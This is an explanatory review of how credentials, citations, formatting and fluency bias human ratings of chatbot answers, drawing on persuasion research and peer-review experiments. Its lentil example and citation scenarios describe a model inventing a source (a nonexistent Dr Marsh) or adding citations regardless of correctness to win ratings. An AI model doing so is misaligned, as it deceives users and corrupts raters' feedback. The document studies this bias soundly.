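# How authority and attractiveness cues affect human ratings of machine-generated text

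## How people rate machine-generated text

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are computer programs that have learned to write by training on large amounts of text. Much of what people want from chatbots, such as an explanation or a cover letter, has no answer key that a computer could use to mark it, so developers and researchers ask people to judge it. The judgements go into public rankings of models, and developers train new models on them.

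People judge a text partly by its content and partly by how it looks and sounds. Readers often rate a text higher when its writer has a title, a confident manner or a pleasant face. A model can produce similar cues by writing in the tone of a specialist, citing sources, putting key phrases in bold and addressing the reader warmly, whether or not its answer is right. Researchers therefore want to know how much these cues change ratings, and when the change is a mistake.

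### Who the raters are

A rater is a person who scores or compares texts. Some raters are unpaid members of the public. On the website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, votes, and only then learns the models' names. The site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

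Other raters are paid. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes how OpenAI hires hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques several generated answers. According to one instruction guide, an excellent response gives accurate help "in a style that is clear, natural and appropriately warm", so the rater has to weigh both accuracy and warmth.

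The workforce that rates machine-generated text is large. Cox's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026) cites an internal document on projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who do this work. Nieman Lab interviewed a freelance journalist who scores anonymised chatbot conversations against a checklist, mostly in half-hour blocks, for about $17 to $20 an hour.

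Some raters do the job badly. Employers have fired contractors for letting a chatbot do the work, and one contractor told Cox they had chosen answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Random choices add noise without favouring any kind of answer. Haste is more worrying because it may bias the ratings. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argued that raters look for shortcuts, and so rely more on fluency and complex wording, which they notice at once, than on factual accuracy, which they would have to check.

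Academic studies mostly recruit raters through crowd-work sites such as Prolific. For *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), 428 Prolific workers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, compared pairs of machine-made interfaces for $16 an hour. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.525 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people often disagreed.

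Specialists are scarcer and cost more than crowd workers. *SurveyLens* (2026) had experts who held or were completing doctorates compare machine-written literature surveys in their own fields. Expertise can also affect ratings. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 components of empathic writing.

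### Scores, error marks and votes

The simplest rating format is an absolute score. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses scores from PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people questioned up to four models at once and rated every answer from 1 to 100.

An overall score does not show which qualities the rater was judging. Hosking and colleagues had one group of Prolific workers score outputs from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important, while a separate group marked the same outputs for ten kinds of error. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less. An output can therefore get things wrong and still receive a respectable score. The models date from 2023 and the tasks were modest (news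 summaries, product descriptions, how-to guides), so the exact weights may not carry over to current systems.

In error marking, raters point out the specific faults in a text. The practice is most developed in machine translation, where professional translators using the Multidimensional Quality Metrics scheme highlight each error and record its type and severity. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024) lists the penalties: 25 points for a passage that is not a translation at all, 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor errors and 0.1 for minor punctuation errors.

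That is slow work, and it needs people with special training. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler method. The rater marks errors as minor or major, without classifying them by type, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. On English-to-German translations, this method ranked 94.9% of the pairs of competitors in the same order as a high-quality expert annotation. Plain 0–100 scores did worse. They left the human translation out of the top group, although the expert error marks had put it clearly first. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that raters giving plain scores are influenced too much by fluency and style. The organisers of a large annual translation contest have since adopted the simpler method (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025).

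Raters' general impressions of an answer also affect the errors they mark in it. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that the model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but that did not make their statements less true, and raters had instructions to judge truth in absolute terms. They still marked the answers as less factual. This resembles the halo effect, in which a favourable impression of one quality spreads to unrelated qualities, except that here the impression was unfavourable.

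In a pairwise vote, the rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Chatbot Arena offers four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. People seem to find comparing easier than scoring. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave practising lawyers machine-written legal work deliberately produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers recovered the intended order in 67% of comparisons when they chose between pairs, and in 54% when they scored with a rubric (a checklist with points). Choosing between pairs also took less than half as long.

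Votes on which model is better are also steadier over time, even when people raise their standards. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million blind Arena votes on pairs of models that never changed. Among the fourteen pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet across 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

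None of this shows that voters choose for good reasons. Yang and colleagues point out that raters can agree closely because they all follow the same surface cues.

### From votes to rankings and rewards

Analysts usually turn votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength score. Write β for strength. The probability that model A's answer beats model B's is

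$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}$$

Only the difference in strength matters. A computer searches for the set of strengths that best fits all the recorded wins and losses. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, did this for Compar:IA, a comparison site that the French government runs, and then put the strengths on a scale familiar from chess ratings, R = 1000 + 400β / ln 10. On that scale the same formula becomes

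$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If model A has a rating of 1400 and model B has a rating of 1000, the exponent is −1, so the probability that A wins is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%. That is ten wins for every loss. With a gap of 100 points, the probability is about 64%. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical Arena model of August 2024 would score about 78% against one of May 2023, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 220 points.

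The formula has no separate term for accuracy. If voters like bold text and model A uses a lot of it, A's strength rises just as it would if its answers were more accurate, unless the analyst applies style adjustment. This method adds measured presentation features to the formula to compare models with those features held equal.

Developers also use votes for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers that a language model has written, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters would prefer. The reward model can score new answers without a person reading them. The developers have the language model write many answers and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' comparisons, and others build the reward from rubric scores. All of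 these methods can encourage the language model to produce features that please raters.

### Cues and the lens model

An authority cue is a sign that a text comes from or rests on expertise, such as a title, an institution, a confident tone, technical wording or a citation. A presentation cue is a feature that makes a text or its source pleasant to look at or read: layout, bold text, fluency, warmth, an attractive author. Suppose someone asks how long cooked lentils keep in the fridge. A plain answer might read:

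> Cooked lentils keep for about four days in the fridge.

The same answer with cues added:

> Cooked lentils **definitely keep for four days** in the fridge, as the food scientist Dr Helen Marsh showed in a 2019 storage trial.

The advice is the same. Dr Marsh and her trial do not exist, but a reader cannot tell that from the text. The bold type adds no information about lentils. "Definitely" might add some if the writer used the word only when sure. A real storage trial would be much more informative.

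Psychologists have a standard model of this kind of judgement, which *Brunswik’s Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) traces to Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik, who worked on perception in the 1920s and 1930s. The judge (here, the reader) wants to know something they can't observe directly, called the criterion, and has to infer it from cues, much as a forecaster infers tomorrow's weather from today's temperature. A cue's validity is how well it predicts the criterion, and its utilisation is how strongly the judge's verdict depends on it.

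The psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinicians in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four cues in the patients' responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on an IQ test was 0.47. Because Hammond had the IQ scores, he could also compare how each cue related to the clinicians' estimates with how it related to measured IQ.

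Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the mathematics. Both the judgement and the truth are weighted sums of the same cues X₁, X₂ and so on, each with some error left over:

$$\text{judgement} = \sum_j w_j^{\text{judge}} X_j + \text{error} \qquad \text{truth} = \sum_j w_j^{\text{world}} X_j + \text{error}$$

People judge more accurately when they weight each cue by how well it predicts the truth and apply those weights consistently. Across 259 judgement tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average correlation of 0.55 between judgement and truth. Their index of how well people's weights matched the correct ones averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues. It averaged 0.71 in tasks with more cues, and a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs has far more than three.

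A cue biases a rating when the judge gives it more weight than its validity warrants, so comparing the two sets of weights is a test for bias. Suppose 60% of answers without a citation are correct, compared with 70% of answers with one. A rater who is ten percentage points more confident in the cited answers has used the citation well. One who is 25 points more confident has overweighted it by 15 points, and one who ignores citations has missed useful information. If the model makes up its citations, and cited answers are correct no more often than the rest, any effect of the citations on the rating is bias.

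An experiment in which citations raise ratings measures how much raters rely on citations, but not how well citations predict correctness. Measuring the latter requires establishing which answers are correct without using the ratings, and that usually takes the most work. The result also applies only to the kind of text studied, since citations in a medical journal and citations from a chatbot may differ a lot in how well they predict correctness.

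### Preference and correctness

The test assumes a criterion, but raters do not always use the same one. People asked which answer they would rather receive may reasonably count a clear layout or a kind tone in an answer's favor. Someone who prefers the bold version of the lentil answer because it is easier to scan has not made a mistake, but would be wrong to let the bold type influence their judgment of how long lentils keep.

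Some features can act as superficial cues and also reflect real quality. Zilinskas and colleagues stress that votes on Compar:IA measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy. They also warn that a longer answer may win because it is more complete, in which case adjusting for length also removes some real quality.

Translation researchers have tried to separate accuracy from fluency. Kocmi and colleagues recount a 2016 recommendation to score translations on whether they preserve the meaning, and to use fluency only to break ties. Chatbot ratings seldom come with a rule like that. OpenAI's contractors have to weigh accuracy and warmth together, and visitors to Chatbot Arena decide for themselves what "better" means. A visitor who votes for a confident answer with bold text may like the style or may mistakenly think the answer is more accurate, and the recorded vote is the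 same either way.

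## Why credentials and presentation sway judgement

Researchers can use the lens model to measure how heavily readers rely on a cue, but it doesn't explain why readers do so or whether they would stop if they knew more or had more at stake. Psychologists studied those questions decades before chatbots existed, mostly in experiments on persuasion. Agreeing with a proposal is different from scoring a text, so their theories may not apply unchanged to raters. But the theories make different predictions about who will be swayed and when, and researchers can test those predictions.

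### Source credibility

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students four short articles on current issues and varied the source named at the end of each. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine carried the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in some booklets and of the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. The net shift in opinion towards the article's conclusion was 23% of cases when most students trusted the source, and under 7% when most distrusted it.

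The students also judged the articles themselves, which is closer to what a rater does, and the source named at the bottom affected their judgements. Among those who already agreed with an article's position, 72% thought its facts justified its conclusion when the source was trusted, against 51% when it was not. Among those who did not already agree, the figures were 50% and 37%. The students learned about the same amount either way, answering 84% of factual questions correctly after a trusted source and 81.5% after a distrusted one.

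Hovland and his colleagues later divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is how able the reader thinks the source is to say what is correct, and trustworthiness is how willing the reader thinks it is to do so. A reader may see a doctor on a drug company's payroll as expert but not very trustworthy, and can think a chatbot well informed but still suspect it of flattery. On this account, anything that makes a source seem more expert or more trustworthy should raise its rating.

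The account does not explain why credentials often fail to increase agreement. By the 1970s, expert sources had increased agreement in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced agreement in a few.

### Shortcuts and careful reading

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, set out to explain those conflicting results. They define elaboration as thinking through a message's arguments in light of what one already knows. They argue that people want to hold correct opinions but can't examine every message, so the amount of elaboration varies from none to a great deal. It depends on motivation, such as whether the topic affects them or they enjoy thinking, and on ability, such as whether they know the subject or are distracted. When both are high, people take the central route and judge the arguments, but when either is low, they take the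 peripheral route and rely on cues such as the source's expertise or attractiveness.

The peripheral route can still involve thought. Petty and Cacioppo compare it to an unprepared student taking a multiple-choice exam who reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer. The student may be thinking hard, but about exams in general rather than the question. Similarly, a rater may study an answer's headings and reference list for five minutes without asking whether its claims are true.

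Chaiken (1980) proposed a closely related theory, now known as the heuristic-systematic model, in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*. Readers process a message either systematically, by working through its arguments, or heuristically, by applying simple rules they have learned from experience, such as that experts' statements are usually true. The rules save effort but are less reliable, so people are likely to use them when a mistake would not matter much. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that people may favour what a message recommends just because they associate it with a pleasant feeling. A presentation cue such as a warm tone could therefore sway even readers who have no rule that warm writers are right.

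Chaiken's first test of the theory gave weaker support than its fame suggests. In it, 183 undergraduates read an interview with a university administrator who had either praised or insulted students and then gave two or six arguments for an unpopular position. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, while the administrator's likability made no clear difference. Among students who expected to discuss something else, likability mattered and the number of arguments made no clear difference. But the effects of likability and number of arguments did not differ significantly between the two groups. A second experiment, with 80 students, did find a significant difference of the predicted kind.

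Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, further objected that a reader can notice that there are six arguments without weighing any of them, so the number of arguments can itself be a cue. A long chatbot answer can likewise look thorough to someone who has only skimmed it. The researchers therefore played 145 University of Missouri students a recording that gave either eight strong or eight weak arguments for a compulsory final exam. Some heard that it came from a class at a local high school, others that it came from a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Half believed the exam might be introduced the next year, and half that it was ten years off.

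When the exam was soon, strong arguments moved attitudes by about 1.1 standard deviations more than weak ones, and the better credential added only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the effect of the arguments fell to about 0.3 and the effect of the credential rose to 0.7. Both shifts were statistically significant, though the shift for credentials barely reached significance.

In the same experiment, the students also rated how qualified the speaker was on an 11-point scale. The Princeton credential raised that rating by 1.1 points, while strong arguments raised it by 2.7. So people infer expertise from what they read or hear, and would presumably do the same with text that has no named author, such as a chatbot's.

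Many raters are more like the students whose exam was ten years away. A contractor scoring strangers' conversations in half-hour blocks has little personal stake in whether an answer is right, and often lacks the knowledge to tell. Timing may add to the effect, because raters normally give their verdict straight after reading, before the influence of such cues has had time to fade. When Chaiken telephoned the students from the first experiment about ten days later, the group with little at stake had lost much of the opinion change produced by the likable administrator, while the other group's opinions had held steady.

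A weakness of the elaboration likelihood model is that one feature can affect judgement in several ways. In the lentil answer, the mention of a 2019 storage trial might work as an argument, because a trial is good evidence about lentils. It might work as a cue for a reader who merely notices that there is a source. Or it might prompt the reader to look up the trial, find nothing and rate the answer lower. Petty and Cacioppo allow all three, so the model makes a firm prediction only when a researcher decides in advance which one applies.

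### The halo effect and processing fluency

The halo effect is an older idea that came from the study of ratings. In *A constant error in psychological ratings* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike observed that raters seemed to form a general sense of each person as good or inferior and to let it influence every specific score. He wrote that they were unable to treat a person as "a compound of separate qualities".

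His evidence was that the scores for different traits agreed too well. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early handbook for people who select staff, reports that one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets correlated at 0.58 for intelligence and leadership, 0.64 for intelligence and character, and 0.51 for intelligence and physique. High correlations do not prove a halo effect on their own, since intelligent cadets may really have been better leaders, but a real link of that size is less plausible between intelligence and physique.

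Chaiken's experiments offer a cleaner case because the experimenter controlled the administrator's behaviour. In the first, students who read his praise of undergraduates rated him as more likable, but also as more expert and less biased, even though liking students is no evidence of expertise on university calendars. In the second, however, the likable speaker gave one argument while the unlikable one gave five, and students rated the likable speaker as less sincere.

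Because of the halo effect, people who rate a text's accuracy, clarity and tone separately may still let their impression of one quality affect their scores for the others. Hosking and colleagues found something similar when their raters marked irrelevant answers as less factual.

Processing fluency is how easy a text feels to read and understand. Readers often treat that ease as a sign of truth, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. The ease may come from the content, because familiar claims are quicker to understand, or from the presentation, such as a clear typeface or a simple sentence. Readers feel the ease but not its source, so they may find a claim more believable because of its typeface. Familiarity does provide some weak evidence of truth, because people probably meet a true statement more often than any particular false one.

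### When relying on a cue is reasonable

When raters cannot check an answer, relying on a cue that usually accompanies correct answers is better than guessing.

Suppose a chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly, and puts citations on 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its incorrect ones. Out of 100 answers, 70 are correct, and 56 of those have citations. Another 30 are incorrect, and 12 of those have citations. A cited answer is therefore correct in 56 cases out of 68, or about 82% of the time. An uncited answer is correct in 14 cases out of 32, or 44%. Bayes' theorem gives the result for cited answers in one line:

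$$\frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{cited})}{P(\text{incorrect} \mid \text{cited})} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \times \frac{0.8}{0.4} = \frac{14}{3}$$

Odds of 14 to 3 are equivalent to a probability of about 82%. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the rater looks for citations. The second, the likelihood ratio, is the rate at which citations appear on correct answers divided by the rate at which they appear on incorrect ones. It is 2 here, so seeing a citation doubles the odds. If it were 1, citations would be uninformative.

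Suppose the developer then changes the chatbot so that it puts citations on 90% of its answers, whether or not they are correct. Out of 100 answers, 90 now have citations and 63 of those are correct, so the accuracy of cited answers falls back to 70%. A rater who still expects cited answers to be correct 82% of the time overestimates their accuracy by 12 points. The error is larger for uncited answers, which are also correct 70% of the time now, while the rater still expects 44%, an underestimate of 26 points.

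Suppose the rater has to give a verdict, and accepts every cited answer and rejects every uncited one. Before the change, this rule gave the right verdict on 74 answers out of 100, slightly better than the 70 that the rater would get by accepting everything. After the change, the same rule gives the right verdict on 66, and the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, rises from 40% to 90%.

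To learn whether a cue is reliable, raters need to find out which answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that always argued for the correct answer for some participants and never did for others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant continued to persuade people 48% of the time, and the reliable one 38%. The study used questions that people find hard to answer unaided, and its cue was the assistant's track record, not a citation. Even so, raters of chatbot answers often work without such feedback, and it is not obvious how they would notice that a cue had stopped working.

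### Is fluent prose still a useful signal?

Zhang and colleagues argue that language models have made polished prose a less reliable sign of competence. Polish used to require education and editing, so readers could treat it as an imperfect sign of competence, but with a language model it now takes almost no effort. The argument draws on the theory of costly signals from economics and biology, in which a signal is believable only if it is too hard to fake. Zhang and colleagues say that readers who still trust polish fall into the "Fluency Trap".

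Chatbots have made polished prose easy to produce. It is less clear whether polish used to distinguish true claims from false ones, and Zhang and colleagues assert that it did without testing it. For polish to be a sign of accuracy, it would have to be not just difficult but more difficult for people who are wrong. Writing well is harder for poor writers, but not for people who happen to be mistaken. In 1951, Hovland and Weiss prepared two versions of each article from essentially the same facts, one arguing yes and one arguing no. The two versions could not both be right, yet one need not have been harder to write well than the other. This tentatively suggests that readers could use polish to judge a writer's schooling and care, and to judge accuracy only so far as it went along with those.

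References are a better candidate. Writers had to find and read a source to cite it genuinely, and they risked exposure if they invented one. That risk was no greater than the chance that someone would look the reference up.

The evidence on readers today is also too weak to support the argument. In an experiment with 81 people, Zhang and colleagues found that participants with no other help rated fluent fabrications at 6.28 on average and true texts at 5.78, a difference that chance could easily produce. The participants could not tell them apart, but showing that fluency misled them would require a comparison with clumsier versions of the same texts.

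Their technical audit gives better evidence about references. They scored 200 answers from a small OpenAI model by how much support a web search found for the claims, and had a larger model mark which answers were false. Correct answers outscored false ones 47% of the time, when a useless score would give 50%. Most of the questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, for which supporting web pages are easy to find, so ordinary questions might give a better result. But the audit shows that a false claim can have plenty of apparent support.

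Signals that are easy to produce can still be informative. If the imaginary chatbot put citations on 95% of its correct answers and 80% of its incorrect ones, a cited answer would be correct about 73% of the time, slightly above the 70% average. When a signal stops being informative, raters find it harder to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but whether they also become too trusting depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and cites sources in every answer, the citations don't help raters find the incorrect answers, yet a rater who believes 82% of the answers is too sceptical.

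### Where the theories disagree

The elaboration likelihood and heuristic-systematic models both predict that cues will have much less influence on raters who are strongly motivated to judge accurately. But Thorndike described raters as unable to judge separate qualities independently, a problem that extra effort would not obviously fix. Careful readers also still notice when a text is easy to read, and that ease may affect their ratings.

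*Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994) found that a source's credibility can sway people even when they read carefully. Participants read a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a source of high or low credibility. When the task seemed unimportant, credibility alone determined their attitudes, even if the arguments were plainly weak. When it seemed important, clear arguments could override credibility altogether. But an ambiguous argument is open to interpretation, and someone who expects the expert to be right may well interpret it in the expert's favour. If so, paying raters more or raising the stakes would help least with answers whose quality is hard to judge.

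Experts should resist cues for a related reason, because they have the knowledge to judge the content. The same prediction follows from the Bayesian account, since a citation adds almost nothing once a chemist has checked the calculation beside it. Both predictions assume that the expert checks the content. Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, swapped the labels on human and machine translations for half of a group of 60 master's students in translation, and found that text labelled as AI drew lower ratings and more corrections. The result suggests that training in a task does not make people immune to cues, though it is weak evidence about veterans because the participants were trainees, most of them under 26.

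Some people like thinking more than others, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Petty and Cacioppo would expect these people to rely less on cues, and Jones and colleagues found that participants who scored high on the trait were the best at resisting persuasion.

Other tests could separate the theories more sharply. Researchers could tell raters that a chatbot invents its references. This would give raters who were relying on the rule that experts are usually right a reason to drop it, but it wouldn't give raters who were responding to a pleasant layout or an easy sentence a reason to change their scores. Researchers could also add references to an answer and ask raters how friendly it sounds. The rule about experts doesn't predict a change in friendliness scores, so if they rise, the halo effect is the likelier explanation.

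## Experiments that change the credentials of a human author

Researchers can measure how much a credential matters by showing different people the same text under different names. If they assign the names at random, any difference in the average rating must come from the name or from luck. Experiments on human authors have found effects ranging from very large to too small to detect.

### Trusted and distrusted sources

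The main results of Hovland and Weiss's experiment come from only 61 students, those who attended all three sessions. The sources differed widely in reputation. Beforehand, 94% of the class rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% said the same of *Pravda*. The effect also varied by topic. On atomic submarines, Oppenheimer's name produced a net opinion shift of 36% and *Pravda*'s produced none. On the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist produced a slightly larger shift than *Fortune* magazine.

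Four weeks later the students answered the same questions again, and the advantage of the trusted sources was gone. The net shift fell from 23% to about 12% for trusted sources and rose from under 7% to 14% for distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggested that students still remembered some of the content but no longer thought of the source when giving their opinion. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Critics later pointed out that the difference between the two trends was statistically significant but the rise for distrusted sources alone was not.

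No group read the articles without a source, so Hovland and Weiss could not tell whether the trusted names had made the articles more persuasive or the distrusted names had made them less persuasive. They called for a neutral baseline in future work.

In 2004, Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research on source credibility. *Authority cues and metacognitive miscalibration in linguistic judgment* (Chen, Ren and Guo, 2026) cites that review alongside Hovland and Weiss as evidence that credibility affects how people judge a message.

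### Published articles sent back to their journals

Yale history students had no special knowledge of submarines or steel. Scientists who review journal papers know the subject, and journals ask them to judge the work itself.

In 1982 the psychologists Peters and Ceci reported resubmitting twelve articles to the psychology journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. The original authors worked in prestigious departments, but Peters and Ceci replaced their names and affiliations with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. That left nine to go through review, and the journals rejected eight, often citing serious flaws in method.

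Armstrong (1982, *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*) described the study to 22 professors who had not heard of it. On average, they predicted that 42% of the reviewed papers would be rejected, but 89% were.

The new names may not have caused the rejections. Armstrong noted that these journals normally accepted about 20% of submissions, and that one acceptance in nine is not significantly lower. If each paper had a 20% chance of acceptance, at most one of the nine would be accepted about 44% of the time. The articles may have first been accepted through good luck that was not repeated when they were resubmitted. This is more plausible given a later experiment, in which the organisers of a computer science conference sent some papers to two committees in parallel. The results implied that only 38% to 64% of accepted papers would be accepted again.

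To separate luck from prestige, Peters and Ceci would have needed a comparison group of similar articles resubmitted under equally prestigious names. Armstrong suggested repeating the study at journals that hide authors' names from reviewers. If those journals rejected just as many articles, the names could not be the reason.

Reviewers may also distrust an invented institution more than a real but modest university, because they have never heard of it. Armstrong found a hint of this in the one accepted paper, which carried the name Wade Johnston and the University of North Dakota. Eight of nine colleagues picked that university as the most prestigious of the six affiliations in the study. But the journals rejected another paper with the same affiliation. Outsiders could not investigate further because Peters and Ceci had promised some journals confidentiality and did not release the papers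 or the reviews.

Armstrong still thought bias against unknown authors and institutions was the best explanation. The data are consistent with that, but also with reviewers who ignore names and disagree a lot with one another.

### Reviewing with and without names

Reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two at a conference on web search and data mining. The experiment split the reviewers at random into two groups and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group.

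Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors, defined as those with at least three earlier papers at the conference and at least 100 publications overall. The odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high as for other papers of the same estimated quality. The multiplier was 1.58 for authors from the top 50 universities and 2.10 for authors from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive recommendation, a multiplier of 1.63 raises it to 41%, and 2.10 raises it to 47%. Average scores were about the same in both groups of reviewers, so the names seem to have changed which papers reviewers favoured without making them more generous overall.

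These papers kept their real authors, who may well have written better papers than other people did. Tomkins and colleagues therefore had to adjust for quality, using the scores from reviewers who could not see names. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019) showed in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* that this adjustment can go wrong.

Suppose that papers by famous authors deserve 7 out of 10 on average and other papers deserve 5. Suppose also that, within each group, half of the variation in blind scores is noise. One paper from each group gets a blind score of 6. The famous author's paper scored below its group's average, so noise probably lowered its score, and noise probably raised the other paper's score. The best estimates of what they deserve are 6.5 and 5.5. Reviewers who can see the names will tend to prefer the famous author's paper even if they ignore the names, because it probably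 is better. The statistical test would count that preference as bias.

Blind scores at the conference were noisy, with a correlation of only 0.38 between two reviewers of the same paper. Stelmakh and colleagues simulated unbiased reviewers and found that a test designed to raise false alarms at most 5% of the time could raise them at least half the time. They did not try to establish whether the conference's reviewers were biased.

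Another difficulty is that reviewers could request papers, and those who saw names requested 22% fewer and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Two reviewers of the same paper may therefore have differed in their interests as well as in what they knew about its authors. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledged this, but also noted that their figures might be too low because the papers themselves carried no names, even for reviewers who could look the names up in the reviewing system.

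### One manuscript under a famous name, an unknown name or none

Researchers avoid unequal quality by randomly assigning author names to a single manuscript. Huber, Inoua and colleagues did this in *Nobel and novice* (2022), using a real finance paper by two economists at the same university: Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and each version showed one of the two names or neither.

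Some invitations named an author. Of the people who replied, 39% agreed to review the paper when the invitation named Smith, compared with 31% when it named no author and 29% when it named Inoua. Because this difference could change who ended up reviewing, the main comparison uses only the 313 reviewers who received an anonymous invitation and first saw a name, if any, on the manuscript.

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
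|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |

This experiment included a version without a name, a baseline that Hovland and Weiss lacked. Compared with that version, Smith's famous name cut rejections by about 26 percentage points, and Inoua's unknown name raised them by about 17.

Reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, and Smith's name made their answers to all six more favourable, including whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Huber and colleagues attribute this to the halo effect. They doubt that reviewers were doing Smith a favour, since few of them would have known him and the reports were anonymous.

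Reviewers with more citations were influenced about as much as those with fewer. This counts against the prediction that experts resist authority cues, though judging whether a paper is important enough to publish leaves far more room for interpretation than checking a calculation.

The study used one manuscript in one field, and a Nobel Prize is about as strong an authority cue as a scientist can have. Some reviewers may also have guessed at Inoua's nationality or ethnic background from the name, which could account for part of the penalty.

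A 2016 experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe had a similar result. An orthopaedics journal sent out a fabricated study under the names of two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 reviewers who completed a report, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable than those who did not.

### Weaker cues and smaller effects

The name of a university seems to matter much less than the name of a laureate. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract. They listed the author's affiliation as a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one elsewhere. Any average effect on the rating was probably very small, between −0.10 and 0.11 standard deviations. Political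 scientists were less likely to pick the abstract for a conference when it came from the prestigious university. The scientists knew that their answers had no consequences, and Nielsen and colleagues allow that the effects could be larger in real reviewing.

In another experiment, the effect of the source also depended on what raters were asked to judge. English clinicians rated the same research abstracts twice, once with a source in a high-income country and once with one in a low-income country. According to *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, the high-income source raised ratings of relevance by 4.5 points out of 100 and ratings of the strength of the evidence by 1.35, which could be chance. The country's name does not change the strength of the evidence in an abstract, but a doctor in England may have good reason to find a study from a similar health system more relevant.

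*Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility* (Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 203, 182 and 206 members of the public in Germany. Participants read a short description of an author and then a text claiming that nature-based measures alone could prevent natural disasters. The researchers had produced the text with ChatGPT but presented it as the author's views.

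In the first experiment, participants, mostly from a university mailing list, rated the text as slightly more credible when its author had a long academic career than when the author had merely become interested in the subject after a flood in their hometown. The averages were 4.85 and 4.47 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In the second experiment, which had a more varied sample, there was no significant difference. The author's gender made no significant difference in either experiment.

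Readers in both experiments noticed the credentials and rated the academic's expertise about 2.4 points higher, but they gave the text little extra credit for it.

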